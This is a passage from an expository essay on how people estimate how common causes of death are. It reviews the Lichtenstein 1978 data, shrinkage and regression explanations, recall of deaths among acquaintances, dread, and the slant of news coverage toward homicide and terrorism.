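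The reversal is uneven, though. At 100,000, the estimates are too low by a factor of 5.5 in the middle column but too high by a factor of 1.8 in the right-hand one. At 1,000, they are too low in both columns. If regression toward the mean explained everything, the two curves would have been symmetrical around the line of perfect accuracy, and Hertwig and colleagues acknowledged that they weren't. They suggested that people might avoid very high numbers or use a form of shrinkage.

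The German curve bends the same way as the original but is lower and steeper, though Gigerenzer describes the two as virtually identical. For a cause that kills 10 people, the German curve gives an estimate of 45 deaths, while the curve for the 1978 group that learned the motor vehicle figure gives about 230.

### Predicting wrong choices from the scatter

Random error should also lead people to choose the wrong cause when they judge which of two is more common. Hertwig and colleagues used the students' estimates to calculate how often this should happen. They treated the estimates for each cause as a bell curve with their actual average and spread. Where the curves for two causes overlap, people will sometimes give the rarer one a higher estimate.

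Suppose the average guesses for two causes are half a unit apart on the logarithmic scale, which is about a factor of three, and the guesses for each have a standard deviation of 0.7. The difference between two guesses, the more common cause minus the rarer one, then has a standard deviation of √(0.7² + 0.7²) = 0.99. The rarer cause gets the higher guess when this difference is at least half a unit below its average, which happens about 31 percent of the time.

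Across the 106 pairs, the predicted proportions of wrong answers correlated at .84 with the actual ones. On 82 of the pairs, the calculation predicted more errors than people made. This may be partly because it treats the guesses for two causes as independent, which Hertwig and colleagues called a simplification. Someone who guesses high for one cause probably guesses high for others too, which keeps the causes in the right order even when the numbers are far off.

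The correlation of .84 is high, but it's weak evidence against a systematic bias. The bell curves are centred on people's average estimates, not the true counts, so any systematic error in the averages also enters the prediction. If guesses scattered symmetrically around the true counts, most people would still choose correctly on every pair. But about 80 percent of the Oregon students chose accidents over stroke, which kills more people. And when Hertwig and colleagues combined this list with lists of cancers and infections, the majority was right on only 152 of 184 pairs. The correlation mainly shows that people's choices and their numerical estimates draw on the same beliefs.

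### Why random error is not enough

The two-slope argument shows what happens when estimates and true counts are about equally spread out. It doesn't explain why they would be.

Suppose people know the true death counts but their estimates contain random error. For a cause that kills 100,000 people, a third of respondents guess 10,000, a third guess 100,000 and a third guess 1,000,000. For a cause that kills 10, they guess 1, 10 and 100 in equal numbers. The geometric means are 100,000 and 10, which match the true counts even though individual guesses are off by up to a factor of ten.

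In general, if the error has nothing to do with the true count, the covariance of the estimate with the truth is just the variance of the truth, and

slope of estimate on truth = var(truth) / var(truth) = 1

The other slope does fall:

slope of truth on estimate = var(truth) / (var(truth) + var(error))

Gigerenzer writes that unsystematic error flattens the curve, moving it away from the line of perfect accuracy. This is true when the error is in the variable on the horizontal axis, but the 1978 graphs had the true counts on that axis and the estimates on the vertical one.

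Hertwig and colleagues' derivation of the argument assumes that estimates and true counts have the same variance. But adding random error to the true counts would give the estimates a larger variance. Noisy estimates can have the same variance as the true counts only if their systematic part is already compressed. The equal-variance assumption therefore includes some of the compression that the argument is supposed to explain by random error.

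Death statistics contain some error, and Hertwig and colleagues mention their fluctuation over time as one source of an imperfect correlation. This error is far too small to explain the compressed estimates. The official counts would typically have to be wrong by a factor of about 16 for accurate estimates to produce a line as flat as the 1978 one.

Averaging many people's estimates directly tests whether random error caused the compression, because random errors cancel. With 39 people, the random error in the average has less than a sixth of the spread of the random error in one person's estimates. If random error did cause the compression, the compression should nearly disappear from the averages.

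It doesn't. richarddmorey, in *Rip of Lichtenstein et al 1978's table 5*, has put the published averages online as a data file, which makes the slopes easy to calculate. For the group that learned the motor vehicle figure, and leaving out smallpox, the true counts have a standard deviation of 1.610 logarithmic units and the average estimates 0.788. The correlation is .887. This gives

slope of estimate on truth = 0.887 × 0.788 / 1.610 = 0.43

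slope of truth on estimate = 0.887 × 1.610 / 0.788 = 1.81

When the true count rises tenfold, the average estimate rises only about 2.7-fold. For the group that learned the electrocution figure, the slopes are 0.53 and 1.57. The pattern doesn't reverse in either group. In the motor vehicle group, a reversal would require the estimates to have at least 89 percent of the spread of the true counts, but they had only 49 percent.

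Averaging didn't create the compression either. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the individual logarithms, so the slope for the group's averages is exactly the average of its members' slopes. The participants' own slopes therefore averaged 0.43.

A later American survey shows the same thing more clearly, because its researchers analysed the individual answers as well as the averages. Hakes and Viscusi (2004), in *Dead Reckoning*, recruited 493 adults in Phoenix, Arizona, told them that 47,000 Americans had died in car accidents in 1990, and asked for the number of deaths from 23 other causes or groups of causes. After some exclusions they had 10,268 estimates from 462 people. With natural logarithms, the curve for the individual estimates was

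ln(estimate) = 5.722 − 0.024 × ln(truth) + 0.033 × (ln truth)²

and the curve for the 23 geometric means was

ln(estimate) = 5.785 − 0.040 × ln(truth) + 0.034 × (ln truth)²

The individual curve accounted for 38 percent of the variation in the estimates, and the curve for the averages accounted for 90 percent. Averaging removed most of the scatter but hardly changed the curve. The curve's slope was 0.52 at the average level of risk, and it predicted an estimate of about 305 deaths for a cause that kills one person a year. People switched from overestimating to underestimating at around 1,500 deaths a year, though the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 710 to 4,320.

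### Shrinkage

If random error alone can't compress the averages, people may pull their guesses toward a typical value because they know their evidence is poor. This can be sensible. Suppose someone's scattered memories suggest that a disease kills 10 people a year, while a typical cause of death on the list kills 1,000. The memories may be right, but there may be many more causes that kill a few hundred people and have left little trace in this person's memory than causes that kill only 10. The best guess is then somewhere between 10 and 1,000.

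Statisticians call this shrinkage. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × evidence + (1 − w) × class mean

The class mean is the average for causes of this kind, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. To find the best weight, treat the evidence as the truth plus random noise. The error of the estimate then has one part that comes from the pull toward the class mean and another that comes from the noise:

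error = −(1 − w) × (truth − class mean) + w × noise

If the noise is unrelated to the truth, the average squared error is

(1 − w)² × var(truth) + w² × var(noise)

A small w increases the first term and a large w increases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives (1 − w) × var(truth) = w × var(noise), and so

w = var(truth) / (var(truth) + var(noise))

If the evidence is perfect, w is 1 and there is no shrinkage, but if it is worthless, w is close to 0 and the best estimate for every cause is the class mean.

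Suppose the class mean is 1,000 deaths, and the true counts and the noise each have a standard deviation of one logarithmic unit, a factor of ten. Then w is 0.5, so each estimate is halfway between the evidence and the class mean on the logarithmic scale. Evidence that points to 10 deaths (logarithm 1) combines with the class mean (logarithm 3) to give an estimate of 100 (logarithm 2). Evidence that points to 100,000 gives an estimate of 10,000. This shrinkage reduces the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from 1 unit to 0.71, or from a factor of 10 to a factor of about 5.

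These estimates are as accurate as the evidence allows, but they look biased to a researcher who knows the true death tolls. For causes that kill 10 people, the evidence is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but on average it points to 10, and shrinkage turns this into 100. For causes that kill 100,000, the average estimate is 10,000. The slope of estimated on true deaths is w, and averaging over more people doesn't change it, because everyone's estimates are shrunk in the same way.

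The people making the guesses can't group causes by their true counts, so they can only ask whether the causes they put at 100 deaths kill about 100 people on average. With the best weight, their guesses are right in this sense, and the slope of truth on estimate is exactly 1.

Individual guesses in Germany fell short of that. The fitted curve for truth on estimate has a slope of 0.74 at an estimate of 1,000. The curve for estimate on truth has a slope of 0.65 at a true count of 1,000, so the guesses were pulled inward and also contained a good deal of random error. Perhaps the students shrank their guesses too little given how little they knew, or perhaps they added error when they turned a vague impression into a number. Carelessness seems less likely, because Hertwig and colleagues paid half of the students partly by accuracy, and this reduced neither their errors nor the variability of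 their answers, although the bonus was at most €3.

If everyone shrinks their estimates, the slope of truth on estimate should be above 1 for averages over many people. Averaging removes the noise but not the shrinkage that compensated for it, so the averages end up too close together. The 1978 slopes of 1.81 and 1.57 are what one would expect. Anyone using those averages to guess the true counts should have spread them further apart.

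Psychologists had a similar model before the German study, the category adjustment model of Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea, which Hertwig and colleagues describe. In this model, people combine detailed information about a thing with what they know about its category, and rely more on the category when they are less certain about the details. The model predicts that people will overestimate small values and underestimate large ones as a side effect of minimising error.

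Shrinkage is hard to distinguish from anchoring, because someone who starts from 1,000 and moves halfway toward the evidence gives the same answers under either explanation. The two differ in where the starting point comes from and how far people move. In shrinkage, people start from a reasonable guess about the class and move further the better the evidence is, whereas an anchor can be any number that happens to be in mind. The effect of the standards in 1978 looks like anchoring, but the standards were true death tolls, so it was also reasonable to use them.

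A better test is whether people who know more give less compressed estimates. In Phoenix, college graduates put heart disease at a geometric mean of 82,571 deaths and other people put it at 27,768, while the true figure was 720,000. The graduates' estimates also rose more steeply with the true counts. Shrinkage predicts this pattern for common causes. For rare causes, it predicts that graduates will give lower estimates than other people, and there was little sign of that. Graduates gave a lower estimate for botulism (542 deaths against 680) but a higher one for fireworks (239 against 223). College may teach people about heart disease but not about fireworks, or it may just make them more willing to write down large numbers.

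Shrinkage with a single weight also can't produce a curve. The Phoenix curve is almost flat for the rarest causes (slope 0.02) and close to accurate for the most common (slope 0.94). Shrinkage could produce this if people have much worse evidence about rare causes than about common ones. That is plausible, but none of these studies measured the quality of people's evidence separately from their estimates, so the weights can only be inferred from the pattern they are meant to explain.

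### Zero and very large numbers

Some of the curve may come from the ends of the scale. Nobody can guess fewer than zero deaths, so for a cause that kills 2 people, a guess can be too low by at most 2 but too high by thousands.

Hertwig and colleagues thought this explained why students did so badly on infectious diseases. A third of the infections on their list had 10 or fewer cases a year in Germany. Diphtheria had one case a year, but the students' median estimate was 1,000. Estimates were off by a factor of about 6 on average for infections, compared with 3 for causes of death and 1.7 for cancers.

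The floor also makes the distribution of guesses very lopsided, so the choice of average matters a great deal. In Phoenix, the geometric mean for heart disease was 41,962, but the ordinary mean was 748,231, slightly more than the true number. The typical respondent badly underestimated heart disease, but a few enormous guesses raised the ordinary mean. The ordinary means are still compressed, since they make heart disease 54 times as deadly as botulism, when it was 360,000 times as deadly.

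People may also avoid giving very large numbers, even when they believe them, which would lower the estimates for common causes. Together with the floor at zero, this could produce the primary bias at both ends of the scale, but it would not explain why estimates are also compressed in the middle. On the 1978 curve for the motor vehicle group, when true deaths rise a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, the estimate rises only about eightfold, from about 400 to about 3,200. These numbers are neither close to zero nor uncomfortably large for people who have just read the figure 50,000.

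### The dispute over people's own age group

Economists have asked whether the estimates are biased given what people have reason to know. Andersson reports that Benjamin and Dougan reexamined the 1978 data in 1997. After accounting for age groups, they could not reject the hypothesis that people's perceptions were unbiased. They suggested that people judge risks more accurately when those risks are relevant to them. A student, for example, gains more from knowing the risks to students than from knowing how many 80-year-olds die of strokes. On this view, the Oregon students had fairly good evidence about deaths among young people, but the researchers asked them about deaths at all ages. The test covered only about forty causes of death, however, so failing to reject the hypothesis is weak support for it.

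In the same year, Hakes and Viscusi, in *Mortality Risk Perceptions*, modeled people as Bayesian learners who combine several imperfect sources of information: the average risk in the population, the risk at their own age, and the years of life lost to a cause of death, with distant years counting for less. They argued that, because information is limited and hard to acquire, people's beliefs should be judged by whether they learn rationally from the information they have, rather than by comparison with perfect information.

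Their results supported rational learning overall, but their measures of risk predicted people's beliefs about large risks much better than their beliefs about small ones. They attributed this difference to the greater benefit of learning about large risks. The weaker prediction for small risks fits the flat left-hand end of the curves.

Benjamin and Dougan collected new estimates with Buschena in 2001, and for large risks they again could not reject the hypothesis of unbiased perceptions. Armantier attributed this result to anchoring, after finding the usual biases in students who answered only about their own age group.

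Armantier did not dismiss the hypothesis entirely, partly because the students' answers about their own age group varied less from person to person. The smaller variation counts slightly against shrinkage, because if it means that students had better evidence about people their own age, they should have shrunk their estimates less and shown a weaker primary bias. But it might only mean that they shared the same ideas, right or wrong.

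Hakes and Viscusi also used the Phoenix survey to check whether people know more about risks to their own sex. The differences between men's and women's estimates did not closely follow the differences between their death rates. The idea that people are accurate about their own group lacks good support, but the economists' broader point, that people can handle poor information sensibly and still give compressed estimates, doesn't depend on it.

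### The same pattern in group sizes

If shrinkage or something like it causes the primary bias, the same pattern should appear when people estimate numbers unrelated to death. It does appear in surveys about the make-up of society, where people overestimate the size of small groups, such as Muslims in the United States, and underestimate large ones, such as Christians. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2018), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, argued that much of this error comes from the general way people process proportions, so it needn't reflect fear of a minority or heavy news coverage.

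Guay and colleagues (2025) tested this account in *PNAS* on about 100,000 estimates from 22 countries. In their model, people who are uncertain about a proportion move their estimate toward a more central value they expected beforehand. The model predicted the errors much better than explanations based on attitudes to particular groups. People also made the same kind of error about groups with no political meaning, such as Americans who have a passport or own a washing machine.

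Proportions have a ceiling as well as a floor, so they need a slightly different scale, such as the logarithm of the odds. A group that makes up 1 percent of the population has odds of 1 to 99. Halfway from there to even odds on this scale is about 1 to 10, or 9 percent. The same shift moves a group of 99 percent to 91 percent. A person who estimates a tiny minority at nine times its real size may therefore have no particular belief about that minority.

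These studies don't prove that shrinkage explains the estimates of deaths. But the primary bias also appears in estimates about washing machines, which makes it harder to argue that it comes from something special about death, such as dread or sensational reporting.

### What shrinkage leaves unexplained

Under simple shrinkage, estimates depend only on the true count and random noise, so two causes that kill the same number of people should get the same average estimate. Fire and drowning each killed 7,380 Americans a year, according to the 1978 figures. The group told the motor vehicle death toll put fire at 3,814 and drowning at 1,989, and the other group put them at 2,918 and 1,425. Both groups thought fire killed about twice as many people as drowning. This difference is a secondary bias, which shrinkage toward a common average cannot produce.

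People surely know more about some causes of death than others, so the weight could vary from cause to cause. This would help explain the estimate for diabetes, which killed 38,950 people. The motor vehicle group's estimate of 2,138 is close to the average for the whole list (about 1,700 for both the true counts and the estimates), as if people knew almost nothing about diabetes and gave a typical number. But varying the weight can't explain the estimate for tuberculosis, which killed 3,690 people. The group's estimate was 966, which is lower than both the true count and the average. A weighted average of two numbers can't be smaller than both, so the evidence in people's minds must itself have been skewed low. The same is true of asthma, which killed 1,886 people and had an estimate of 769.

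Shrinkage toward separate averages for different kinds of death doesn't explain the estimates either. In the German statistics that Hertwig and colleagues used, the average disease on the list killed 4,835 people, the average accident 860 and the average natural hazard 25. Someone whose estimates shrank toward these averages would give a disease a higher estimate than an accident that kills the same number of people. The Oregon students tended to do the opposite. They estimated 4,878 deaths from stomach cancer, which killed 95,120 people, and 86,537 deaths from all accidents together, which killed 112,750.

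## Recall of deaths among people one knows

Shrinkage can't explain why people judge fire much deadlier than drowning, but differences in what they remember might. Hertwig and colleagues used the number of deaths that participants in Germany recalled from each cause to predict which of two causes people would judge deadlier. These were the first numerical predictions of such judgments from the availability heuristic.

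### Four mechanisms

The researchers compared four ways people might judge which of two causes of death is more common. In each, a person has a number for each cause, called a cue, and tends to choose the cause with the larger number.

To measure availability by recall, the researchers asked 40 people how many deaths from each of the 41 causes on the 1978 list they could recall in their social circles.

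The cue in fluency is how easily a person processes the name of a cause of death, which stands in for ease of retrieval. The researchers assumed that people process a name more easily if they have read it often, so they counted phrases such as "died from breast cancer" (3,302 occurrences) in a large archive of German newspapers. In a second study, they instead measured how quickly each participant recognised the name of a disease, and ignored differences of less than a tenth of a second.

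Regressed frequency is the idea that people keep a rough count of deaths from everything they see, hear and read, and that this count is accurate except for being pulled toward the average. It builds on a proposal by the psychologists Hasher and Zacks that people automatically register how often events occur whenever they pay attention to them. The researchers did not measure the count in participants but estimated it by moving each official figure 10 percent of the way to the average for the list, because students in an earlier study had shown about that much regression.

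In the risk-category mechanism, people know only roughly how deadly each kind of cause is. Someone who doesn't know how many people die of ovarian cancer or lightning can still choose ovarian cancer as the more common cause of death by knowing that diseases kill more people than natural hazards do. The cue is the category's average in official figures, again moved toward the overall average.

The same rule turned all four cues into predictions:

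share of people choosing a = A / (A + B)

Here a is the cause that kills more people, A is its cue value and B is the cue value of the other cause. Equal values predict an even split, and if one value is three times the other, the prediction is that 75 percent will choose the cause with the larger value.

Recall counts from a later Swiss study by Pachur and colleagues show how this works. Their 85 students remembered an average of 0.87 deaths from stroke and 1.59 from accidents of all kinds. Stroke killed more people in Switzerland, about 2,790 a year compared with 2,090, so stroke is a:

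share choosing stroke = 0.87 / (0.87 + 1.59) = 0.35

Recall therefore predicts that about two-thirds of people will wrongly choose accidents. (The researchers in the German study also moved the recall counts 10 percent toward their average, which would change 0.35 to 0.36.) Regressed frequency predicts that 56 percent will correctly choose stroke. The Swiss students' median estimates were 500 deaths for stroke and 1,000 for accidents, which fits the prediction from recall.

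### The results of the contest

Hertwig and colleagues tested the predictions on the 1978 causes of death, 24 types of cancer and 24 infectious diseases that German doctors must report. For cancers and infections, students judged which disease had more new cases a year, and the recall counts included anyone who had had the disease. In the first study, 110 students judged the original pairs of causes, or pairs from a set of ten cancers or ten infections. In the second, another 80 students judged every pair of cancers or every pair of infections.

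| Study and set | Pairs analysed | Correct choices | Rank correlation of recalled cases with true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, causes of death | 103 | 71.2% | .77 |
| First study, cancers | 45 | 68.2% | .61 |
| First study, infections | 36 | 80.6% | .43 |
| Second study, cancers | 276 | 62.8% | .46 |
| Second study, infections | 276 | 62.1% | .36 |

The students did about as well on causes of death as the Americans had in 1978 (73.7 percent). Infections were easiest in the first study partly because the true numbers in those pairs differed widely, with a median ratio of 72 to 1.

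The researchers measured fit by the root mean square difference between the predicted and actual percentages for each pair, which gives a typical error in percentage points. This error was 19.8 for recall, 20.5 for regressed frequency, 26.6 for fluency and 29.2 for the risk-category mechanism. Fluency did well only for cancers. The risk-category mechanism failed badly for cancers and infections because it predicts that people can't tell one cancer from another, but they could.

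The deaths in a person's circle are a sample of the deaths in the population, so a cause that kills many people will usually have killed more of the people one knows. Recall and regressed frequency therefore often favour the same cause, and for causes of death their predictions correlated at .71. This overlap helps explain why the two tied, even though psychologists had mostly used availability to explain mistakes and regressed frequency assumes that people's knowledge is nearly correct.

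The most useful pairs for comparing the two cues are the 199, out of 736, for which most participants chose the rarer cause or disease. Regressed frequency can't predict a wrong majority, because moving two true counts toward the same average leaves them in the same order. Recall predicted a wrong majority for 162 of the 199 pairs, but also for 74 pairs on which most participants were right. Overall, recall predicted the majority's choice for up to 625 pairs (85 percent) and regressed frequency for 537 (73 percent). Recall presumably lost this advantage in the overall fit because its misses were larger, as small counts can easily produce lopsided predictions.

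This is good evidence that people use something other than an imprecise memory of the true figures. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because at least 167 of the 199 pairs came from the second study, which covered only new cases of cancer and infection. The students in that study also made their choices before reporting the cases they recalled, so their choices may have affected what they remembered or wrote down. The test on causes of death avoids this problem because its recall counts came from other people.

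The tie also depends on the formulas used. Regressed frequency moves the counts toward their average on a linear scale. The average for the German list is about 40,700 deaths because a few entries, such as "all disease", are enormous. The formula therefore adds about 4,070 deaths to each cause, which is much larger than the differences among rare causes. Homicide killed 800 Germans a year and lightning killed 7, but the formula predicts that only 54 percent of people will choose homicide as the more common cause. A version that moved the counts on a logarithmic scale would make very different predictions for such pairs.

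In the second study, the researchers also checked which mechanism best matched each student's choices on pairs for which the mechanisms predicted different answers. Recall was the best match for 22 of the 31 students they could classify in the cancer group, but regressed frequency was the best match for 17 of 26 in the infection group. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that people have several strategies and switch between them. That is plausible, because most students know someone who has had cancer but few know anyone who has had Q fever.

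### How well recall tracks the death statistics

The correlation of .77 contradicts the 1978 assumption that people recall about as many deaths from rare causes as from common ones. But causes that differ so much in frequency easily produce a high correlation, and the correlation was lower among cancers alone and among infections alone.

A weaker form of the 1978 assumption may still be right. In the Swiss averages that Pachur and colleagues published, recalled deaths rise only about 2.4-fold for each tenfold rise in true deaths, based on a regression line on logarithmic scales that leaves out causes with no deaths or no recalled deaths. The median estimates rise about 2.8-fold. If people judged from what they recalled, their estimates would therefore be compressed even without any shrinkage.

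Heart disease killed 390 times as many people in Switzerland as drowning, but the students recalled only five times as many deaths from it. The reason for this compression is not obvious. Hertwig and colleagues suggested that any death in one's own circle, whether from a plane crash or a heart attack, is rare and dramatic enough to be remembered. If so, recalled deaths should be roughly proportional to true ones, at least in a circle that resembles the population. The students' circles were probably young, which would explain some of the compression. People may also count a schoolmate's cousin who drowned as an acquaintance, but not a schoolmate's grandfather who died of a heart attack.

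The counts are also unreliable. The Swiss students reported an average of 1.92 deaths from motor vehicle accidents but only 1.59 from all accidents, which include motor vehicle accidents. The label evidently affects which deaths people think of.

### Recall compared with dread

If people judge causes of death by how they feel about them, dread should predict their choices better than recall does. Pachur and colleagues tested this in two studies at the University of Basel. In the first, 33 students compared all 276 pairs of 24 cancers. In the second, 85 students worked on the 1978 list. Each student also reported deaths in their social circle and rated the causes on characteristics associated with dread, such as whether a risk is voluntary and whether it is certain to be fatal. Students in the second study also directly rated how much dread each cause evoked.

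The researchers asked about risk in three ways: which cause kills more people, which cause represents a higher risk of dying from it, and how much the government should spend to save one person from each cause. The second question leaves people free to decide what "risk" means. For the third, the researchers used the amounts to work out which cause in each pair a student would put first.

The table gives the percentage of choices that each cue predicted correctly, counting only pairs for which both cues made a prediction. For the second study, it uses whichever measure of dread predicted choices better.

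| Question | Recall | Dread |
|---|---|---|
| Which cancer kills more? | 74.0 | 54.4 |
| Which of the 1978 causes kills more? | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Which of the 1978 causes is the higher risk? | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Money to prevent one cancer death | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Money to prevent one death from a 1978 cause | 77.6 | 75.1 |

Recall predicted judgments of frequency better than dread did in both studies. The cancers provide the clearer test because dread and recalled deaths were almost unrelated across them (a correlation of .04), and dread predicted judgments about them little better than chance. On the 1978 list, people tended to feel more dread of the causes from which they recalled more deaths (a correlation of .73), so judgments based on one cue could often be mistakenly attributed to the other.

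For felt risk, the difference between recall and dread was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that dread matters more when people judge how risky something is than when they estimate how many people it kills, but the evidence is weak. Recall's advantage over dread shrank only from 4.8 points to 2.3, different students answered the two questions, and the researchers didn't test whether that change was larger than chance would produce. They did find that dread mattered more, relative to recall, when people decided how much to spend on saving a life than when they judged frequency.

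Pachur and colleagues tested whether recall predicts estimates only because both follow the true death counts. They removed the influence of the true counts from both, and the correlation was still .50 for the 1978 causes. Lichtenstein and colleagues had found a correlation of only .19 between personally known deaths and the secondary bias, but they had removed the influence of the true counts only from the estimates. The Swiss correlation would be about .29 by their method, so the two results are fairly close. In 2024, Pachur combined the American, German and Swiss data and also found very strong evidence that recall predicts estimates after allowing for the true counts (a Bayes factor of about 120).

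Some of the errors remain unexplained. Drowning killed about twice as many people in Switzerland as fire, and the students recalled slightly more deaths from it, but they estimated 40 deaths from fire and 26 from drowning. Dread explains little of this, since the dread ratings for fire and drowning were nearly the same. Estimates for breast cancer also didn't follow recall. In both Swiss studies, students recalled more deaths from it than from lung cancer but correctly estimated that lung cancer kills more people.

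### Sampling from a small circle

Judging a risk by counting the deaths one remembers among people one knows is like taking a poll. The estimate can be wrong even if the count is correct, because the sample may be too small or unrepresentative.

Suppose one disease kills twice as many people as another, and someone knows three people who died of one or the other. Each of the three has a 2/3 chance of having died of the more common disease. The chance that at least two of them died of the rarer one is

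3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27

or about 26 percent. So about a quarter of people with perfect memories, who count each death once, will conclude that the rarer disease is the deadlier. Errors of this kind differ from person to person and mostly cancel out in a large group.

People of the same age and background tend to know the same sorts of people, so the errors they make by judging from their own circle don't cancel out. In *Intuitive judgments of social statistics*, Pachur, Hertwig and Rieskamp (2013) asked 40 students in Berlin how many members of various sports clubs they knew. The students named 93 members of basketball clubs and 12 members of gymnastics clubs, although German gymnastics clubs had almost 24 times as many members. By the recall rule, only 11 percent of such students should judge gymnastics to be more popular. Most would be wrong because of whom they knew, even if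 vivid memories and news coverage had no influence. The same reasoning may apply to the Oregon students who ranked accidents above strokes as a cause of death.

The 2013 study also proposed the social-circle heuristic, in which a person may choose between two causes of death without counting everyone they know. They start with themselves, then consider family, friends and acquaintances in turn, and choose the cause with the higher tally in the first group where the tallies differ. Someone with one relative who died of leukaemia and none who died of bladder cancer would choose leukaemia, even if three acquaintances had died of bladder cancer. Under availability by recall, the same person would count the deaths across all the groups and choose bladder cancer.

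For cancer deaths, the two rules made the same prediction 99.5 percent of the time, since students remembered only about four cancer deaths each. Both predicted about 75 percent of choices correctly. The sample size and accuracy match those of the 2012 cancer study, so this was probably the same data and not a replication. Deaths are too rare in students' circles to show whether people stop searching their memory early.

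More common things are better for this purpose. In *How does instance based inference about event frequencies develop*, children and adults judged how common first names were in Germany, and a model of limited, ordered search through their social circles best described most adults' judgments. Schulze, Hertwig and Pachur (2021) developed further models of this kind of sampling in *Who you know is what you know*. Hecht, Pachur and Schulze (2024), in *People Discount Digital Social Information in Social Sampling*, found that people give less weight to online contacts than to offline ones when they judge how common something is in society.

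People also seem to adjust what they find in their circles before applying it to everyone else. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2012), in *Social sampling explains apparent biases in judgments of social environments*, modelled this with data from a representative Dutch sample of 1,646 people. Participants estimated how characteristics such as wealth and work stress were distributed in the whole population. Three months later, most of them did the same for their own social contacts. The model is

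population estimate = average + s × (share in circle − average)

where the average is taken over all the levels of a characteristic and s is between 0 and 1. With seven levels of income, the average share is 100/7, or 14.3 percent. If 10 percent of someone's circle are at the lowest level and s is 0.5, the model predicts an estimate of 14.3 + 0.5 × (10 − 14.3), or about 12.1 percent.

This adjustment uses the same arithmetic as shrinkage, with the person's social circle as the evidence. Galesic and colleagues suggested that it might come from noise in memory, from starting with an even distribution, or from a deliberate correction by people who realise that their friends resemble them. Participants described their own circles quite accurately. Averaged over the whole sample, these descriptions were closer to the true Dutch distribution than participants' direct estimates of it.

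Nobody in that study estimated deaths, but the model shows how the two patterns from 1978 could arise together without any special attention to dramatic events. An unrepresentative circle of acquaintances would lead people to overestimate deaths from some causes and underestimate deaths from others, which is the secondary bias. Moving all the estimates toward the average would add the primary bias.

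### Causes with nothing to recall

All of this evidence about deaths comes from measuring what people remember, without trying to change it. Pachur and colleagues acknowledged that they could not show what caused the judgments, and suggested experiments that prompt people to remember particular deaths or make a cause of death seem more dreadful. Their participants were mostly young women, who may have known few people who died.

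Even if recall does cause judgments, it can guide only some of them. The Swiss students remembered different numbers of deaths for 25 percent of the cancer pairs and 29 percent of the pairs from the 1978 list. For the rest, they remembered equal numbers, often zero for both. On the 1978 list, students chose correctly 75 percent of the time when the numbers differed and 61 percent when they were equal.

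Dread seems to explain some of the choices that recall does not. When recall did not indicate which cause kills more, dread predicted 61 percent of choices between cancers and 65 percent of choices on the 1978 list. The researchers also tried to describe each student's choices with a rule that combined the two cues. About a third of the students fitted a rule that used recall first and dread only if recall failed, and another third fitted a rule that added the two together.

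The recall rule gives 0/0 for two causes that have killed nobody in a person's circle, so it makes no prediction. It favours a cause with a remembered death over one without, but doesn't supply a number for the cause without. None of the Swiss students remembered anyone who had died of syphilis or of poisoning by vitamins, yet their median estimates were 12 deaths a year for syphilis and 10 for vitamin poisoning, so they evidently got these numbers from somewhere else.

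## Newspaper coverage and estimates of causes of death

People who know nobody who died of syphilis may still have read about such deaths, so the news is an obvious possible source of their estimates. The usual explanation for their errors is that newspapers report murders and tornadoes and ignore diabetes, so people overestimate how many deaths murders and tornadoes cause. Daniel Kahneman wrote in 2011 that "estimates of causes of death are warped by media coverage". Pachur collected similar statements from textbooks and popular books, and found that the evidence behind them came almost entirely from the 1978 study.

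The argument is that newspaper coverage of causes of death is distorted and that people's estimates are distorted in the same direction. The evidence for distorted coverage is much better than the evidence that people's estimates follow it.

### What the news reports

Lichtenstein and colleagues examined 184 days of the local daily, the Eugene *Register-Guard*, covering alternate months of a year beginning in January 1975. They counted the deaths it reported from each of their 41 causes and measured the space it gave them, excluding photographs.

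The newspaper reported 278 deaths from homicide and 29 from suicide, although suicide killed more Americans. Homicide coverage took up about 5,040 square inches, more than coverage of all accidents and diseases combined. Diseases killed 15 times as many people as accidents, but the newspaper reported 715 accidental deaths and 111 deaths from disease. Relative to the national death tolls, it reported accidental deaths about 100 times as often as deaths from disease. The 36 tornado deaths it reported may have been all that occurred in the country on those dates.

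Nineteen causes never appeared. Four of them (diabetes, breast cancer, tuberculosis and cancers of the digestive system) together killed almost 170,000 people a year. The other fifteen were fairly rare or, like smallpox, killed nobody, so their absence from one newspaper is less surprising. Botulism was among them, which is a problem for the usual explanation because people overestimated botulism more than almost any other cause. But a count of reported deaths can miss other coverage, and the 1978 article reproduces a newspaper headline about botulism outbreaks.

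Barbara Combs and Slovic reported similar evidence from a second newspaper in a 1979 companion article, *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death*. In a passage that Pachur quotes, they wrote that all forms of disease "appeared to be greatly underreported", while tornadoes, fires, drownings, homicides and accidents stood out as overreported.

Recent counts cover many more articles and show the same slant. Isch's *Death in the news* reports that between 1999 and 2020, major American news outlets published one article about heart disease for every 323 deaths from it, one about homicide for every three deaths, and 36 about terrorism for every death. The study covered 14 risks and 823,406 articles, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. Changes in the number of deaths from a risk accounted for only about 2 percent of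 the changes in its coverage, so the amount of coverage gave readers little indication of which risks were growing.

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares the causes of American deaths in 2023 with their coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. It includes the 12 leading causes of death plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56 percent of deaths from these 15 causes but 7 percent of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. Coverage differed little among the three outlets despite their different politics. The study's methodology (Acisu, 2025) describes a check against more than 200 American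 news sources, which gave similar results.

The most extreme of these ratios call for some caution. Acisu counted articles that mentioned a cause repeatedly, whether or not they were about anyone dying of it. An article on insulin prices counted towards diabetes, and one on terrorism in a foreign conflict counted towards terrorism. Reports on the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 would have raised terrorism's share of coverage, but the comparison included only the 16 people whom terrorists killed in the United States. So the figure of 18,000 exaggerates how badly the news misrepresents American deaths. Similarly, the search terms for homicide included "assault" and "shooting", which many people survive. The counting method doesn't explain the neglect of heart disease as easily, since the same broad rules applied to it.

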